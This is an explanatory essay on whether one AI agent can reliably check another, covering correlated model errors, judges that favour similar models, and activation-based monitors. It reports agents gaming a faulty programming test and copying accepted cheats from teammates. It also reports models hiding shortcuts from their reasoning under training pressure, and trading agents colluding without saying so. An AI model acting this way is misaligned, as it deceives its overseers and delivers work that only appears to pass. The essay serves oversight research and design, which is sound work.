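Anthropic builds both Claude Code and the classifier that checks it, yet the classifier stopped most of the dangerous commands in the company's test. In Project Vend, by contrast, a manager running on the same model as the shopkeeper approved most of the shopkeeper's requests for leniency. A shared developer or model is therefore not enough to predict whether one agent can check another. That depends on how often the two are wrong about the same cases, which researchers have begun to measure.

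### Two views of a second agent

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites Microsoft's cloud adoption guidance, which recommends using several agents where compliance rules require a boundary. The guidance gives an example from financial services, in which one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it. This separation helps even if both agents run on the same model, because the company can give each agent only the permissions it needs.

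Critics reply that such agents may be separate in name only. *Agentic Separation of duties*, a post in the CTO Advisor newsletter, describes a company that uses separate agents to write code, review it, approve its release and audit the controls. If all four share the same model, platform and permissions, the post argues, the company has many agents but "one monoculture". Giving an agent a new prompt or persona does not change how the underlying model reasons. The post recommends separating the models and governance as well as the roles, so that the checker has a different owner, different incentives and its own authority to block a decision. Jing quotes another critic, who points out that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

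A company can find shared permissions by reading its configuration. If the agent that prepares payments can also instruct the agent that approves them, the company can see the fault before either agent has handled a payment. Shared mistakes are harder to find because they appear only when both agents handle the same difficult case.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, Gradient Institute, 2025) distinguishes two ways a checking agent can share the weaknesses of the agent it checks. In "monoculture collapse", agents fail on the same inputs because they run on similar models. This can affect two agents that never communicate, so using a different model for the checker might help. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently, which can happen even between quite different models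 if one reads the other's work.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. It left out the other questions because two good models agree on most questions simply by being correct.

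| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In one of the closest matches, a model from Google and another from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

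In a third test, which was closer to a checker's work, twenty models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared a sample of the ratings with their own. When one model rated a candidate higher than the researchers had, other models tended to rate that candidate higher too. For a typical pair of models, the correlation between their differences from the researchers' ratings was about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

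A simple example shows what this does to a checker. Suppose the checker answers each question itself and approves the strategy agent's answer if the two match. Suppose also that the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the strategy agent gets wrong, which is an invented figure. Its miss rate is then:

if wrong answers match only by chance: 0.50 × 0.33 = 17%

if they match as often as on Helm: 0.50 × 0.60 = 30%

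Kim and colleagues tested judges that work this way, using the most accurate model from each company. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underestimated models better than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had missed. A company that uses a cheaper, weaker model to check a stronger strategy agent should therefore expect it to block some good decisions as well as miss some bad ones.

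Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges marked written answers. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, compared with 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, with 51% correct against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

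To compare models of different accuracy, the researchers measured how far their agreement exceeded chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of ten-option questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they would agree on about 81% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 0.47. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

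All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves. Better models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, so the researchers adjusted for accuracy. After this adjustment, the correlation between similarity and score was weaker but still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The researchers warned that shared blind spots may grow just as people find models' mistakes harder to spot and rely more on AI checkers.

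Both research teams published in the first half of 2025, so their percentages may not hold for current models. Most of their evidence comes from exam questions. A checker that inspects a payment or a command does a different job, and recognising a bad action may be easier than answering an exam question correctly.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Errors can also pass from one agent to another while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording their design and predictions before running them.

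Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The agent was instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent either failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent made its code return the expected wrong answer.

In most experiments, a program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Its decisions were binding but based on poor evidence, so it accepted submissions that cheated and rejected correct code.

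Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These agents all ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
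| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

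In the teams' first round, when the record was empty and agents had nothing to copy, 33% still cheated. Vaid traced this to a statement in the instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when the instructions included that statement, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record when it was left out. Telling a strategy agent exactly what its checker looks at can therefore encourage it to satisfy the check instead of doing the task.

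Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting an agent between tasks may therefore remove much of the effect.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no label marked any submission as accepted. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

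Copying does not explain all of this. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. The spread also depended on the task. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

About four-fifths of the agents in the 17 experiments ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results show that cheating can spread quickly between agents, but not how often it does in companies.

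### What a veto left behind

In one experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic label with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer ran on gpt-5.6-luna, the same model as the workers, and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is good evidence that two agents on one model can check each other. The model reliably recognised cheats as a reviewer, even though it usually copied accepted ones as a worker. However, the cheats were fairly easy to recognise because the code named specific test inputs, which the rules explicitly prohibited.

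The workers then saw the cheat in the shared record, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 (34%) cheated anyway. Some of the 59 might have cheated without seeing it. This experiment had no comparison group with an empty record, and in the other experiments between 0% and 44% of agents cheated without seeing a cheat, depending partly on whether their instructions mentioned acceptance. Vaid got stronger evidence by showing agents the same accepted cheat with or without a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The note reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied work that was marked as a violation.

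A reviewer that vetoes every cheat still protects the finished product, since rejected code does not go into use. But it faces more attempts if the rejected code stays where other agents can read it, and each attempt is another chance of a miss. If the reviewer approves 1 cheat in 172 and its reviews are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of 100 cheats is:

1 − (171 ÷ 172)^100 = 44%

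If the checking agent misses one cheat, the damage could be much greater than that cheat would cause alone, because nearly every gpt-5.6-luna agent copied a cheat labeled as accepted.

Warnings worked best when they came early and reached the agents directly. When the record had no labels, a teammate's warning in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. A note in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

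Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and sending warnings before that point. Vaid also wants researchers to test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading. A company could easily remove it by keeping rejected work in a separate log that auditors can read but other agents cannot. The agent that proposed the work would still need to know why the checker rejected it.

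### When a checker's verdicts become training data

A company might also train its strategy agent on the checker's verdicts so that the agent makes fewer bad proposals. This training strengthens whatever behaviour earns approval, including harmful proposals that the checker fails to recognise. The agent's remaining errors may then be the ones its checker is worst at catching.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the relevant passage. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which training penalised the model for shortcuts that it mentioned in its reasoning. Three things changed during the run:

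- Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A supervisor who counted only mentions of shortcuts would have seen a large improvement. If the features in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. When Google removed the reasoning from view in a comparable run, mentions stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, though the runs were small.

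Hiding the reasoning from the checker during training may not fully solve the problem. Vaid cites 2026 research in which models also began to conceal their cheating when training penalised only their final actions. It is safer to keep at least one checker out of training and use it to measure the result. If this reserved checker's miss rate rises while the training checker reports fewer problems, the agent has probably become better at passing the check without becoming safer. The reserved checker should not be a copy of the training checker, because a copy may miss the same cases.

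Shared weaknesses matter for everyday monitoring too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one advanced agent to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. The institute's pre-release model tests indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

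### A different model as the checker

Giving the checker a different model is the most obvious way to reduce shared mistakes, but it may help less than a company expects. Kim and colleagues estimated that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy choose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time if they come from different companies and have different architectures, and about 54% of the time if they share both. Switching to an unrelated model therefore reduces the overlap, but only to about three times the 13% expected by chance.

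Accuracy can affect how often two models make the same mistake more than whether they share a supplier. On Helm, the rate at which two models chose the same wrong answer was about 2 percentage points higher when they came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were more accurate by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores vary. A company that uses the two best models from rival suppliers may therefore get fewer mistakes overall, but the two models will share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain.

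Using a different model as the checker may help more when the danger is rule-breaking. In Vaid's experiments, gpt-5.6-luna copied nearly every accepted cheat and Claude Opus 5.5 copied none, a much larger gap than those between suppliers on exam questions. But the reviewer running on gpt-5.6-luna also caught almost every cheat, so switching it to another model could have lowered its miss rate only slightly.

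A company can choose a checker for its own system by testing several candidates on the strategy agent's past mistakes. The best choice is the one that misses the fewest mistakes with an acceptable rate of false blocks, even if it comes from the same supplier as the strategy agent. Kim and colleagues similarly advise measuring the error rate of each combination of model and judge against known correct answers. The company would need to repeat the test whenever either model changed.

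### Evidence, fixed rules and people

Using a different model for the checking agent does not help if both agents read only the same forged invoice. Calling the supplier on a known number would expose the forgery. Vaid's hidden tests also provide outside evidence, because an agent can't tailor its code to a test it has never seen. Where such evidence exists, using it is often more worthwhile than changing the model, since it can correct both agents at once. It is less useful for judgements such as whether a customer deserves a refund, which have no agreed answer to look up.

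Fixed rules avoid many of the weaknesses that language models share. Jing found that splitting the work between a planner, a rule-based gate, an executor and an auditor, all inside a sandbox, cut successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. A rule can still give wrong results when the information it uses is poor. Vaid's automatic labels, for example, rejected some correct code and accepted some cheats.

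Human reviewers make different mistakes from language models, but in Anthropic's experiment they caught few of the cases the classifier missed, and they tire quickly. To limit their workload, a company could send them only the cases on which two AI checkers disagree. But if both checkers make the same mistake, they won't disagree, and no person will see the case. The company should also ask people to investigate a small random sample of the actions that both checkers approved. Even 50 careful investigations a week would give some estimate of how many shared mistakes get through.

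A company can apply these remedies only to agents it controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divide deployments into three tiers:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What it means for a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It can choose the checker's model, evidence and powers |
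| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules | Each needs the others' agreement to test or change their agents |
| Open environments | No central authority | A company may know nothing about the agent on the other side |

The last column applies the framework to checkers. Suppose a buyer's agent orders goods and a supplier's agent confirms the price. The two companies have different owners and opposing interests, which satisfies the critics' demand for separate governance. Yet both agents may run on the same model and misread the same clause in the contract, and the companies may not know which model the other uses. They could agree to disclose their models or share test results, but neither could impose this alone. Reid and colleagues also warn that, as agents interact more, the workload on human overseers can exceed their capacity to intervene.

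### Reading a model's internal signals

Barclays has tried a different source of evidence, the signals inside language-model agents. In October, Mannix (2026) reported in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* that the bank had built a research system that reads these signals and flags when an agent is about to do something risky.

Monitors of this kind use a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while producing each word. A researcher records these numbers during examples of good and bad behaviour, then looks for a pattern that separates the two. The monitor raises an alarm when the pattern appears during real work. Because it does not rely on the agent's explanation of what it is doing, it might still catch an agent that leaves its shortcuts out of its reasoning.

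Vaid used a simple version on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The scale ran from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent with explicit permission to cheat. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted averaged 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without the label averaged 0.35. This suggests the model treated the label partly as permission. But the margins of error overlapped, so the difference is too uncertain to support a reliable alarm.

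*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) studied whether a trading agent would go along with collusion when another party framed the request in different ways. Some agents agreed in their messages but did not make the trades, while others made the trades without saying they agreed. A checker that read only the messages would have been wrong about both. Between 17 and 24 internal features in the later parts of the model separated the agents that went along from those that did not. Nobody has yet tested whether these features also separate misconduct from legitimate trading. If they don't, a monitor that relied on them might block many ordinary trades.

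*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) argues that a monitor should estimate the chance that an agent's next action will be risky by combining internal signals with the agent's circumstances, including the actions open to it. A signal linked to cheating matters more when the agent can release a payment than when it can only read a file. A bank would therefore need to calibrate its monitor for each job it gives the agent.

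Another obstacle is getting access to the model's activations. Vaid could read Llama's because Llama's developer publishes the model for anyone to run. A bank that rents a closed model over the internet normally receives only the text it produces, so the bank would have to rely on the developer to run the monitor. The developer would then control both the strategy agent and the main evidence about it, and might have a commercial reason to keep alarms rare.
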